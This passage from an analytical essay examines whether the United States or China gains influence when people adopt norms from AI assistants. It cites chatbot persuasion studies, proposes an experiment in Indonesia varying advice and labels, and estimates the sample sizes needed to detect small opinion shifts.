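The United States gains nothing obvious if she takes the advice without associating it with America. It could still advance a milieu goal if many people like her came to want the same institutions it wants. Sweden would gain just as much if it also wanted those institutions.

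People might credit China for a useful assistant. In the TikTok experiment, the videos that showed off Chinese technology were among the most persuasive, and a good free assistant could impress people in the same way. The assistant would also give China a channel for political messages. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time in a NewsGuard test. The same assistant could therefore give advice about parents that looks American and also repeat Beijing's account of Taiwan.

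People who adopt norms from an AI assistant may credit the product rather than the country it comes from. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, before talking to a chatbot labelled Chinese, Americans trusted its intentions less than those of one labelled American (d = 0.26), although they thought both equally competent. Both chatbots then persuaded them about equally. So people can accept an AI's arguments without first trusting the country behind it. The published measures don't include opinions of China or the United States, so the study cannot show whether either country gained.

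China's control is also limited. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* notes that anyone can adjust DeepSeek's models, so a local company could remove the political slant and change the family advice.

An experiment could test these possibilities by giving Indonesians the same assistant but varying its advice (American-leaning or locally adapted) and its label (American, Chinese or none).

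| Who gains | What the tester should find |
|---|---|
| The United States, through credit | American-leaning advice improves opinion of the United States, but only under the American label |
| The United States, through a milieu goal | American-leaning advice raises support for institutions that Washington wants, under every label |
| China, through credit | The Chinese label improves opinion of China, whichever advice people get |
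| Neither state | People's family values change, but their views of both countries and their policies do not |

### Measurements that would show a gain

A tester who wants to show that a state has gained needs outcomes that go beyond the norm itself.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the country | Separate questions about its people, culture, government and foreign policy | Liking the chatbot |
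| Support for its policies | Support for a specific agreement, with the partner country varied at random | Support for the benefits, whoever the partner is |
| Private action | Signing a petition, or choosing where to study | Differences in cost or visa rules |
| Government decisions | UN votes, military cooperation and public contracts, before and after assistants spread | A change in trade, aid or the party in power |
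| Use of its standards | Laws and technical rules that follow its model | Rules that come bundled with the only available product |

No published study of AI assistants appears to have tested whether a state makes any of these gains when users adopt one of its norms from an assistant. The experiments on users measured writing, opinions, moral judgements or value priorities. The TikTok experiment came closer because it included questions on favourability, policy and a petition, but it tested videos made to promote a country, and family advice from an assistant does not promote one.

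Adding such questions to the long experiment on default and adapted assistants would cost little. With 1,600 people per group, the experiment could detect a change in opinion of the United States of about 0.1 standard deviations (d = 0.1). An indirect gain, through adopted norms, would probably be much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that using the assistant raises individualism by 0.1 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of individualism improves opinion of the United States by 0.2 standard deviations. Opinion would then improve by only 0.02 standard deviations, which would take about 40,000 people per group to detect.

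A government might not notice such a change. If a fifth of adults used the assistant, national opinion would improve by 0.004 standard deviations. In a country split evenly between favourable and unfavourable views, about one person in 600 would switch from an unfavourable view to a favourable one.
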